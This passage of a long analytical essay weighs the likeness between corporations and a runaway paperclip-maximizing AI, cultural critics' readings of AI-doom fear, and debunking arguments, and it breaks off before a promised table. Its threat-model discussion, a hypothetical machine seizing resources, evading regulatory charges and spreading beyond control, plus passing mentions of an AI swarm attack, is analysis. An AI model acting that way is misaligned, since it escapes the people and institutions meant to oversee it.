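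The most useful example in the talk is the car industry. Stross conceded that it is not a pure paperclip maximizer on its own. But together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, it forms a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents. Nobody in the system wants those deaths, which are a side effect of selling cars. Stross also credited government with much of the improvement in cars since the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were optional. Seat belts, crumple zones and emissions limits all came later. His example therefore also shows governments reducing the harm without abolishing the companies.

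Stross saw two ways for this kind of control to fail. An industry can capture its regulator, often because the people who understand a complex technology have worked for the companies that sell it. Regulators can also act too slowly. The European Union's rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies appeared in 2011, when websites were already widely using other ways to track people. When the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service, the company was already eight years old and operated around the world.

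Stross then turned from companies to computers and forecast harm that people would do with AI. His first example was software that searches social networks for persuadable voters and sends each of them tailored propaganda. He blamed much of the trouble on a decision in the mid-1990s to pay for the web with advertising. Doctorow recommended the talk on Boing Boing but thought Stross had the cause wrong. He argued that if websites had been funded by tiny direct payments, the same companies would have learned to extract those payments just as ruthlessly. If Doctorow is right, changing how a company earns its money does little to change its behaviour, which is close to Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence.

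Stross remarked in passing that regulation works poorly against companies that use corruption and bribery, and would work even worse against "true AIs", because they would evolve too fast for the law to keep up. He did not forecast that a machine would seek power for itself. But his remark implies that a runaway machine would be like a corporation but harder to control, which counts against using his talk to dismiss AI doom.

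### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Calling a corporation a superintelligence is a stronger claim than calling it a slow AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, rejects the stronger claim in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on the reference website Arbital. A corporation far outperforms any individual at work that many people can share. For example, no single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. At work that can't be divided, a corporation does about as well as its best employee. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at Go even if it had chosen its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large number of people who chose their moves together.

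Adding people helps less and less, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If 100 people each suggest one idea independently, the best will score about 150 on average. With 1,000 people, the best will score about 165. Ten times as many people therefore add only 15 points, and the company benefits only if its managers can tell which idea is best. A machine might have ideas that no number of people would think of or recognize as good.

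AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* makes a similar point using Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, which are based on speed, the number of minds working together and the quality of thought. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves even that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing group. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* takes the opposite side and argues that organizations are intelligent, since economists routinely model them as having preferences and they are powerful at achieving what they pursue. That is a fair reason to call a company an agent, but an agent can pursue its goals well without being more intelligent than people at most things.

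Bostrom's paperclip machine has one fixed goal. Companies must earn revenue, but Stross acknowledged that they also pursue their stated business, new markets and whatever the person in charge wants. A company can drop its original product and go into another business, which the paperclip machine would never do. This difference matters less for Carlsmith's argument, which does not depend on a machine with a single fixed goal.

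A company needs workers and customers, so it could not kill them all and stay in business, whereas Bostrom's machine needs people only until it can replace them. The first companies had to sell to humans, but automation could make companies less dependent on people. In *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined one company that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses the robots to mine more steel. The two could trade indefinitely, even if no human wanted either product. He admitted that the real economy is vastly more complicated and that he did not know whether such a loop could sustain itself.

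**Speed.** A large company can divide up a huge task and finish it sooner than one person could. But it cannot think faster than its staff, and it usually reacts to surprises more slowly than they would. Governments are also slow, but they have often been fast enough to regulate companies, because companies are made of people too. Arbital lists much faster thinking as one of the strongest differences between a company and a paperclip maximizer, and Stross concedes this difference by calling corporations "slow AI".

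Once a capable AI program exists, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Companies are harder to copy. Doctorow complained in Pluralistic's *Rights for robots* that corporate personhood lets the ruling class manufacture new "people" at scale, and anyone with money can set up more companies, but registering a second company does not duplicate the first one's engineers, who took years to train. Yudkowsky adds that a paperclip maximizer's copies would all share one goal and cooperate perfectly, whereas a company that hires more people gets more disagreement.

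**Unity of purpose.** The people in a company have lives and interests outside it. An executive may pass up a profit because she is afraid of prison, or because she is tired. Yudkowsky grants that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the rest of the world, but notes that the people running them would object to being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that turned everyone into paperclips, including its own members. But companies do not usually pursue an interest that harms all their directors, employees and shareholders at once.

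Every company has to deal with rivals of its own size, governments, trading partners and public opinion, and a court can punish its managers personally. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might profit, but the people who took the risk would not receive all of the benefit, and they would be the ones to go to prison. A program has no comparable private interest for a court to threaten. Stross and Doctorow both emphasize that lobbying and regulatory capture weaken the law's hold on companies, but few companies can ignore the law altogether.

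Yudkowsky's comparison has its own weakness, because he sets corporations with all their known faults beside an imagined machine at full strength. The differences he lists are good reasons not to predict such a machine's behaviour from that of companies, but they are not evidence that anyone will build it. A real AI system might be slower, less unified or more dependent on people than the one he describes.

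### A hundred acres of strawberries

We can measure the resemblance with an invented example. A valley has 100 acres suitable for strawberries. One acre's crop sells for $100 minus $1 for every acre planted in the valley, and costs $20 to grow. Each planted acre also does $60 of harm to people downstream, which nobody pays for.

Competing growers will keep planting as long as the price covers their costs. They stop at 80 acres, where the price has fallen to $20, the cost of planting an acre. If the government charges them $60 an acre, to match the harm, an acre costs them $80, and they stop at 20 acres. A single grower who owned the whole valley would plant less, because each extra acre lowers the price of the entire crop. This monopolist would make the most money by planting 40 acres without the charge and 10 with it.

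A machine that values only the number of strawberries plants all 100 acres, with or without the charge. The table shows the result in each case. Its last column is the total that buyers would have been willing to pay, minus the growing costs and the harm. It leaves out the charge, which only moves money from growers to the government.

| Who decides | Charge per acre | Acres planted | Price of an acre's crop | Total harm | Net benefit to everyone |
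|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Competing growers | $0 | 80 | $20 | $4,800 | −$1,600 |
| Competing growers | $60 | 20 | $80 | $1,200 | $200 |
| Monopolist | $0 | 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Monopolist | $60 | 10 | $90 | $600 | $150 |
| Strawberry machine | $0 or $60 | 100 | $0 | $6,000 | −$3,000 |

The example supports the analogy in one important way. Without the charge, competing growers do four-fifths of the harm that the machine does, without malice. Every grower may know about the people downstream, but the price of strawberries gives none of them a reason to act on it. Alexander makes a similar point about Facebook in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. The company "knows" that people enjoy offline friendships because it is made of people who know it, but it has no incentive to use that knowledge.

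The charge also gives the monopolist a reason to interfere with government, as in the regulatory capture Stross describes. It cuts the monopolist's profit from $1,600 to $100 a season, so it would be worth paying up to $1,500 a season for lobbyists or bribes to get the charge removed.

But a company will fight a charge only if fighting costs less than the charge would. The monopolist would not spend $2,000 to escape a charge that costs it $1,500. If the government made lobbying expensive enough, the monopolist would pay the charge and plant 10 acres. Because growers already care about money, the government only has to make the harm expensive, without persuading any grower to care about the people downstream.

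The machine's only use for money is to grow strawberries. Growing them across the whole valley costs $2,000, the charge would add $6,000, and the crop sells for nothing. So the machine has a reason to find $8,000 somewhere else, or to stop anyone from collecting the charge. It will use any resource for this that it cannot turn into strawberries more directly, and if it runs out of land, it will have a reason to acquire the next valley. It also has no reason to stop when customers want no more strawberries.

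The monopolist's 40 acres fit poorly with one part of Chiang's comparison. He described the strawberry machine as growing until it had a monopoly, like a successful startup, but a company with a monopoly usually makes more money by producing less. A startup that is still buying market share is a better match. Stross described Uber as subsidizing its drivers to put competing taxi firms out of business, and a company doing that will lose money to grow, much as the machine does. The company can keep this up only as long as investors expect to get their money back.

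The example also suggests that the agent's goal matters more than whether it is made of people or software. An AI system that cared only about profit would plant what the monopolist plants, and a charge would restrain it as long as it had no cheap way to avoid paying. If companies could reliably build such machines, controlling AI would look much more like regulating business. Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting ones, is a reason to doubt that they could.

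### What follows from a close resemblance

Some people use the comparison to argue that AI is not especially dangerous. AI Impacts, a research group, has listed the objection that an argument for AI risk "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations". Corporations have goals that differ from humanity's and are in some ways more capable than any individual, yet they have not wiped anybody out. The argument must be flawed if it would also have predicted disaster from the invention of the company.

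This is a serious objection to any argument that infers catastrophe directly from different goals and great ability. But its strength depends on why companies have not been catastrophic. If the reason is that they need workers and customers, move slowly and answer to courts, their record offers little reassurance about a machine without those restraints. A commenter discussing Stross's talk on the forum MetaFilter made the related point that companies exist within a society and can introspect and adapt to some extent. That is a reason to worry less about companies, but it applies to machines only if they turn out to have the same qualities.

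Others use the comparison to say that corporations are the real danger, as if this settled whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky calls that "derailing" unless the speaker has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently unlikely. Alexander makes the same complaint in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, where he compares a fusion power plant to a star. Both work by fusion, so stars are, if anything, evidence that a fusion plant is possible, and nobody would conclude from the resemblance that stars are the real power plants and engineers will never build a fusion plant.

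Alexander places corporations and future AI systems in a wider class of non-human optimizers, processes that push relentlessly towards one result and ignore much of what people value. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, markets for money and politics for winning elections. He accepts that members of this class will be alike in some ways, but warns against taking the comparison too far. His account explains how a company full of decent people can still behave badly, which Chiang, Stross and Doctorow also want to explain.

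Critics of capitalism and people who fear AI disagree less here than either side tends to suppose. If corporations closely resemble runaway AI, their history contains many cases in which people set up a goal-seeking system, discovered that its goal left out something they cared about, and regulated it late or badly. That would support the fear of machines that pursue the wrong goal faster than governments can respond. Every complaint about existing companies, including those building the machines, would also still stand. If the resemblance is weak, we can learn little about AI from the history of companies, and the case for or against AI doom has to rest on evidence about the machines themselves.

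## Critics who read the fear of AI as a symptom

Companies may be a poor guide to what machines will do, but a literary critic can use their resemblance to the runaway machine to ask why people in one kind of economy tell this particular story. The critic treats the story's details as clues. This method, which the French philosopher Louis Althusser named symptomatic reading in the 1960s, takes a text or belief as a sign of social conditions its author does not acknowledge. The critic claims to infer those conditions from a novel, a theory or a fear much as a doctor infers an unsuspected disease from a patient's cough.

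Fredric Jameson, an American Marxist who died in 2024, was the best-known critic to read this way in English. A. O. Scott of The New York Times, quoted in Against the Current (2025), called him "the most prominent Marxist literary critic in the English-speaking world" and added that this made him "a fairly obscure figure". One of his sentences is much better known than he is, and Chiang alludes to it at the end of his 2017 essay.

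### Jameson's saying and his method

Many people credit the philosopher Slavoj Žižek or the critic Mark Fisher with the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism, but the New Statesman (2024) calls it "pure Jameson". O'Toole (2019), in *imagine end of the world vs. end of capitalism*, traced it to Jameson's 1994 book *The Seeds of Time*. In it, Jameson wrote that people seemed to find "the thoroughgoing deterioration of the earth and of nature" easier to imagine than the breakdown of late capitalism, perhaps because of a weakness in their imaginations. He gave the shorter version in 2003 and attributed it only to "someone". Goranson (2019), writing on the same mailing list as O'Toole, suggested that Jameson was half-remembering a passage by Paul Gilroy about Bob Marley, but that passage dates from 1997, three years after Jameson's first version.

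Jameson's 2003 essay *Future City* is about shopping and the architect Rem Koolhaas, who had described modern buildings as a kind of spreading junk. After citing the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism, Jameson revises it. He sees in Koolhaas "the attempt to imagine capitalism by way of imagining the end of the world". He also describes what he takes to be the secret method of science fiction, which is to pick one harmful tendency in the present and expand it until it destroys everything. He was not writing about AI, but his description closely fits the paperclip maximizer.

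Jameson set out his method most fully in *The Political Unconscious* (1981), where he argues that a story deals in imagination with a conflict that its society cannot resolve in practice. He takes an example from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. The Caduveo of Brazil had a rigid hierarchy and painted their faces with patterns that combined two conflicting kinds of symmetry. Lévi-Strauss interpreted these patterns as an imaginary resolution of tensions between ranks that the Caduveo had no institution to resolve. He drew his evidence from the design itself, so his interpretation did not require the painters to say or know that the patterns had anything to do with rank.

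Chiang's conclusion has the same form. From one detail of the doomsday story, the machine's drive for growth and monopoly, he infers that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously" put startup culture into the story. This is closer to Jameson's revision than to the saying Chiang cites, because Chiang's capitalists are imagining capitalism by imagining the end of the world.

### How to tell a good reading from a bad one

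A symptomatic reading infers a cause from a detail, so it can be wrong about either one. The critic may have introduced the detail. The stationery company that makes the paperclip machine look like a portrait of business appears in O'Connell's retelling but not in Bostrom's original.

The machine's appetite for resources may simply follow from the subject, as water does in a story about a submarine. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that would explain it this way. A critic who thinks the thesis is wrong can still ask why people believe it, but a critic who leaves it out has not shown that the appetite needs a social cause.

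Another check is whether the proposed cause was present when and where the fear appeared. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. Startup culture cannot explain his expectation, because he worked at a British university and cited a Victorian novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Capitalism in general could, since Turing lived under it, but so did nearly everyone else who has thought about computers, and most of them did not expect machines to take control.

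A reading that nothing could count against is the hardest failure to detect. If a technologist says that he never had his own company in mind, the critic can answer that the projection was unconscious. Jameson was more careful about his largest claim. In *Postmodernism*, Jameson (1991) took the many announcements of the end of ideology, art or social class as signs of a new historical period. He acknowledged that the case for such a period depended on the hypothesis that a radical break had occurred around the end of the 1950s, which a historian can dispute.

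### O'Connell's metaphor and its rivals

Mark O'Connell's book *To Be a Machine* came out in 2017, the same year as Chiang's essay. He looked back on the book in The Irish Times in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. O'Connell had not believed the predictions of AI doom when he first heard them in San Francisco, London and Oxford. They interested him because they showed how Silicon Valley's rationalists thought, and their reasoning, taken to extremes, seemed to him a kind of madness. He writes that he doesn't "buy it now any more than I did 10 years ago".

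He does accept that the apocalypse has a "poetic truth", and has always read it as a metaphor for rampant capitalism and for what technology can do to people when very rich individuals and companies control it. He ends by calling today's technology industry a paper clip maximiser that treats human lives as raw material for profit. As a personal example, he notes that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it used illegally to train its models, and jokes that it might end all life on Earth to avoid paying.

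O'Connell claims less than Chiang. He can call the story a good metaphor for capitalism without showing that anyone invented it for that reason, so none of the checks above would weaken his claim much. But a metaphor can be apt whether or not the literal statement is true, and he disputes none of Carlsmith's premises in his column. He concedes that AI has become significantly more powerful, and he mentions recent attempts to use Claude to make biological weapons as a real threat. His remark that Silicon Valley has lobbied relentlessly against regulation would, if anything, strengthen the premise about incentives to deploy. His disbelief may be justified, but he gives no reason for it about the AI systems themselves.

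Other writers attribute the same fear to a different cause. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay of April 2026, argues that ordinary people abruptly began to expect technology to destroy civilization after the First World War, when writers everywhere predicted that ever stronger weapons would do so. According to the essay, the public had no such fear during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light changed city life after the 1860s, and it hardly noticed when Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out. If this history is right, industrial war produced a dread that more than a century of industrial capitalism had not. The essay makes sweeping claims about the mood of whole populations, and a follower of Jameson could answer that capitalism itself had changed by 1914. Unlike O'Connell, however, it dates the supposed cause.

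An essay published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, treats the fear of AI as part of a habit of predicting the end of the world that is far older than capitalism or machine guns. Its author compares AI doom to the predictions in a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. The list is a fair warning about human credulity, but it is weaker as evidence about extinction, because if such a prediction had come true, nobody would be left to add it to the list.

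Capitalism, industrial war and an ancient taste for apocalypse could all have contributed to the fear of AI. Each reading looks persuasive alone because each critic compares the fear with one possible cause and finds a resemblance. To choose between them, someone would have to find cases where one cause is present without the others, as the Palladium essay tries to do with its dates. That essay also states that every prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern.

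### Who gets to speak for AI

Philip Ball, a British science writer, is concerned more with whom people believe about AI doom than with what the story means. Writing in Prospect in the autumn of 2026, he finds it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher at Anthropic, set off a panic over claims Bostrom had made in 2014. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is dismayed that so few journalists asked where such numbers came from.

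He answers that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. It could draw on a long tradition of stories about artificial beings, from *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity. The industry also cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the news media are credulous towards industry insiders, whether they predict paradise or extinction, and put other critics in a "sceptics box".

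This explains much about the coverage. Building a language model does not make someone an authority on the odds of extinction, and a reporter ought to ask how a researcher arrived at 10 per cent. It explains the origin of the idea less well. Bostrom was an academic philosopher, and Stephen Hawking, the other early prophet Ball names, was a physicist. Hinton left Google to speak more freely. The industry may have amplified the warning, but several of the people who gave it credibility did not work in the industry when they spoke.

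Ball says his real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", though he also makes some claims about the machines. He calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for a machine that can match people at any mental task, scientifically meaningless. He argues that in practice the term covers a mix of measurable, commercially useful abilities and leaves out empathy. That may be a good objection to the term, but it doesn't address Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns skill at tasks that confer power. A machine could be excellent at strategy and persuasion without any empathy, and most people would find that more worrying. Ball also points out that some of AI's greatest successes come from specialized models such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but their success is not evidence that a general model will fail.

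Katz (2020), in *Artificial Whiteness*, asked a similar question before ChatGPT existed. He noted that the media were already discussing whether AI would kill everyone, then asked why people were talking about AI so much "now". That question is worth asking whether or not AI turns out to be deadly.

Considering who is speaking can also make a reader more afraid of AI. An essayist in The Point, an American magazine, weighs the possible biases of people who warn about AI and finds one who does not seem to have them. The essayist concludes that the chance of disaster, or even extinction, must be higher than it had seemed. Ball and this essayist are both suspicious of such warnings, but the essayist uses that suspicion to decide whom to believe.

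### Science fiction as an instruction manual

Charles Stross offered a more specific explanation in a November 2023 talk in Stuttgart, "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from a joke about a technology company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus from a novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross opened with "a heartfelt apology" for his part, as a science fiction writer, in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs (quoted in Werdmuller, 2023). He said that these men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

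The British government had just held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) quotes Stross as saying that the summit's "panicky agenda" seemed to come from stories by entertainers like himself. He accuses very rich people of trying to manipulate investment markets with "shadow puppets" dreamed up from fiction they half remember from their teens. He thinks the effect on government policy is inadvertent. Unlike Chiang in 2017, he doubts the sincerity of at least some of the talk of AI danger.

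The economist Noah Smith noticed a problem with this history. *In defense of science fiction* points out that Stross blames an older tradition, the American magazine fiction of Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell, which promoted capitalism and the colonizing of new frontiers. Billionaires who took that message from it had understood the authors correctly. This is almost the opposite of the Torment Nexus joke, in which the company misses the point of the book. Both could be true of different books, but then Stross needs evidence about who read which books and how they interpreted them.

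Stross's theory also has difficulty explaining fear. It describes people who mistake a dystopia for a road map and want to build it. Someone who reads about a murderous computer and concludes that people should not build one has taken the story as a warning, which is how Stross says such stories should be taken. His theory therefore fits plans for Mars colonies and digital immortality much better than it fits AI doom. Stross also calls the safety agenda "bullshit", but in the passage on Bletchley he supports this by describing the agenda's literary origins and its promoters' interests, not by disputing Carlsmith's premises.

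Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, takes a similar view of what technology executives read. In a 2026 interview about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, she told the journalist Chris Hedges that they treat H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* as an instruction manual for conquering planets. Wells was a socialist who wrote against empire. Lepore uses the term "artificial state" for government by machine. She thinks it arose mostly by accident over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but that a few men who run huge companies now want to replace democratic government with their own rule.

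Lepore finds a precedent in the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to run society without elections, money or politicians. People would have had numbers for names. Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather, led the movement in Canada and later moved to South Africa, soon after it adopted apartheid. Lepore treats him as a link between technocracy and the manifestos of Silicon Valley. The two sets of ideas are strikingly similar, but the family tie adds little to the parallel. Haldeman died in 1974, when Musk was two, so any influence must have come through relatives or books, and Lepore would have to trace it through them.

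Hedges began the interview with Coxon's warning and the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of AI systems. Lepore replied that hers is "really not a book specifically about AI". She explains why powerful men want machines to govern, and that wish is consistent with Carlsmith's premise that people will have strong incentives to deploy such machines. She does not address whether the machines would stay under those men's control.

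### The TESCREAL genealogy

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticize, have given the most detailed account of where ambitions for AI came from. Their 2024 paper uses the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
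- Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement, and flourished in the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism expects machines to improve themselves until they far surpass us.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to colonizing space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky is a central figure.
- Effective altruism tries to do the most good by means of evidence and calculation.
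- Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics, and Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their findings in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Early eugenicists tried to change who had children. A second wave, beginning in the 1990s, hoped to improve people directly through genetic engineering and other technology. Transhumanism connects the two waves because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI grew out of transhumanism. They also point to a continuing obsession with IQ and to leading figures who support the work of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence.

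In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had expected to find only a subtle connection. She changed her mind when she read Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI in a 2007 book and also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. She said he wanted AGI in order to create beings that were no longer human. Goertzel stated this aim himself, which makes it good evidence about him but much weaker evidence about an engineer who joined an AI company in 2025 for the salary. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this, writing that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone in it subscribes to them.

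In the same conversation, Torres said that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, share with doomers a vision of a digital, spacefaring future, and that the two groups differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. If so, the genealogy is an account of why people want to build AGI, but the ancestry the two groups share cannot explain why one is afraid and the other is not.

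Gebru and Torres make one substantial claim about machines. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A tester who does not know what a machine is for cannot list the conditions under which it must work. This supports the third premise of Carlsmith's argument, that safe systems will be much harder to build than tempting ones. Gebru and Torres want companies to build well-defined systems instead, which would relieve many people who fear AI doom. The two camps disagree about the purpose of safety talk, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes as language the movement uses to evade accountability.

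Ozy Brennan replied with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label can help a confused outsider. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Republicans and Democrats would look similarly united to a medieval peasant. But Brennan complains that Torres, mainly in other writing, treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

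Brennan also disputes the critics' account of why people worry about AI. Gebru recalled someone telling her, more than a decade earlier, that even a tiny chance of extinction by AI outweighs everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Brennan answers that hardly anyone has reorganized their life around a one-in-a-billion risk. Those who worry generally expect powerful AI within decades and think the danger is considerable. For someone who believes that, some concern for people alive now is reason enough to worry, without any theory about trillions of future people. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction in 30 years. Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does.

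The critique has also drawn objections from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote an essay comparing it to a conspiracy theory in which a cabal of rich men promotes a single toxic ideology. They want a left-wing futurism in its place, and they discussed their objections on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The comparison is too harsh, because Bostrom did take part in several of these movements and Torres can list the offices and institutions that connected them. But these connections are better evidence of how ideas spread than of what everyone in the network believes.

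*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves. It traces Gebru and Torres's language about secular religion and false paradises to Christian theologians of the early and middle twentieth century, who were arguing about whether history leads to a kingdom of God on Earth. The author thinks this debate shaped the modern left without the left noticing. If so, the critics of TESCREAL have also inherited a doctrine without knowing it.

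## Does the origin of a fear count against it?

Even if Chiang is right that technologists see their own ruthlessness in an imaginary machine, concluding that no such machine threatens anyone is a further step. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized that step in his January 2018 reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, which is partly a complaint about amateur diagnosis.

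### Alexander's reply

Alexander writes that in his own practice he is very reluctant to assume a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient well. He describes amateurs who hear a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids," decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are then shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. The patient could be projecting and still be right about her husband, and the only way to find out whether she is right is to look into what he does.

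Alexander also thinks resemblances are too easy to find. He jokes that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who helped science departments take resources from the humanities, and that Watson and Crick imagined a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. The same method would produce a plausible story about any belief, true or false. If a critic could have found a resemblance whether or not anybody was projecting, finding one is weak evidence of projection.

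This is a little unfair to Chiang. Einstein's link with black holes is a pun, whereas companies and the strawberry machine really do both pursue one result and ignore much else, as Alexander agrees. That makes Chiang's explanation more plausible than the one about Einstein. But a resemblance between two things is not evidence against either of them, as Alexander's example of the fusion plant and the star is meant to show. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, he notes, but astronomers never had to consider the budget when deciding whether black holes existed.

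Alexander's last comparison is with Hollywood. Many film stars speak out about global warming, and when he was writing, the film industry was in a harassment scandal. A writer who ignored the climate scientists could say that the stars were projecting their own moral failings onto carbon dioxide. Alexander claims that this looks sillier than Chiang's essay only because readers already accept that global warming is real.

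Another difference is that climate scientists had long temperature records and well-tested physics, so nobody had to trust a film star's opinion. In 2018 the case for AI doom consisted mostly of reasoning about machines that did not exist. People who cannot check a claim themselves have to rely on the judgement of those who make it, so they can fairly ask what shaped that judgement. Alexander's parallel is a good reply to anyone who treats the believers' faults as a refutation, but those faults may still be a reason to trust the believers less.

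### Did Chiang need a verdict on AI?

Several commenters replied that Alexander had misunderstood what Chiang's essay was about. One, komponisto, read Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons tech billionaires give for fearing AI. This would be an argument against AI risk only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang thinks the opposite. Another, danielsodash, called the essay neutral about AI, or at worst complacent.

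That defence fits most of the essay. But after granting that the doomsayers are probably sincere in their fears, Chiang writes, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Taken alone, this is true of any sincere fear, but he goes on to say that the fears reflect a fault in the technologists instead. He also tells readers that "We don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division". That is a judgement about AI, and a reader who found it reassuring understood it correctly.

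Alexander also overstates his case when he says Chiang argues that the analogy proves the fears absurd. Chiang assumes they are absurd from the start, and his few reasons for not worrying about AI are about the machines themselves, such as the limits of AlphaGo Zero. His longer argument in The New Yorker in 2021 was also about machines. Olsen quotes his conclusion that the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, becomes less plausible the more closely we look at its assumptions. Chiang can therefore stop inferring that AI is safe from the claim that fear of it is a projection, and still keep his other reasons for not worrying.

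One exchange in the comments was about AI itself. A reader called Sniffnoy complained that Alexander had not answered Chiang on the subject, and Alexander said he would if Chiang ever made an argument about it. Sniffnoy then pointed to the passage in which Chiang says a superintelligence might just as well be a benevolent genie or a mathematician. Another reader, Peter, answered that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory would not stop a dangerous system from appearing elsewhere. If superintelligence can take many forms and many people are trying to build it, it is not enough for most of those forms to be safe.

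### The genetic fallacy and the debunking argument

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. The German chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but the evidence for the ring came from laboratories. Similarly, even if Musk first thought of a runaway machine while contemplating his own companies, such a machine might still be possible.

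Sometimes, though, the origin of a belief gives us reason to stop relying on it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that their belief came from the pill no longer has a reason to hold it, because they would have believed the same thing if Napoleon had won. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It shows that a person would hold a belief whether or not it was true, so the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it. The belief may still be true, as it is in this example, since Napoleon did lose.

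To debunk the fear of AI by pointing to its origin, a critic would have to show that technologists would fear runaway machines even if such machines posed no danger. Chiang suggests a mechanism that could produce this fear regardless of the danger, but he does not show that it operated. If it did, the rest of us should stop treating the technologists' alarm as an expert warning. The same test applies to people who are calm about AI. The head of a technology company has reason to feel relaxed about its products whether or not they are safe, so Zuckerberg's complacency in 2017 was not good evidence that AI was safe.

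A debunking argument works against testimony, where one person relies on another's judgement, but it has much less force against reasons a reader can examine. Someone who doubts everything about Musk can still ask whether machines with different goals would tend to seek resources, and whether engineers could reliably prevent it. The origins of the fear can also matter here, because money and enthusiasm influence which arguments people develop. If rich donors pay dozens of researchers to improve the case for AI doom and hardly anyone to look for its faults, the published case will look stronger than it should. The remedy is to look harder for the missing objections, since they could turn out to be good or bad.

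### The same point in numbers

Suppose a reader gives AI doom a 10 per cent chance before learning that many technologists fear it. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the danger would be real in 100. Suppose also that Silicon Valley's habits of mind would make technologists afraid in 90 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 90 per cent of the safe ones. They would then be afraid in 90 dangerous worlds and 810 safe ones. The danger is real in 90 of the 900 worlds where they are afraid, which is still 10 per cent, so learning of their fear should not change the reader's estimate.

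Now suppose that technologists would be afraid in 90 per cent of the dangerous worlds but only 30 per cent of the safe ones. They would then be afraid in 90 dangerous worlds and 270 safe ones, so their fear raises the chance of danger to 90 in 360, or 25 per cent. The table adds two other cases.

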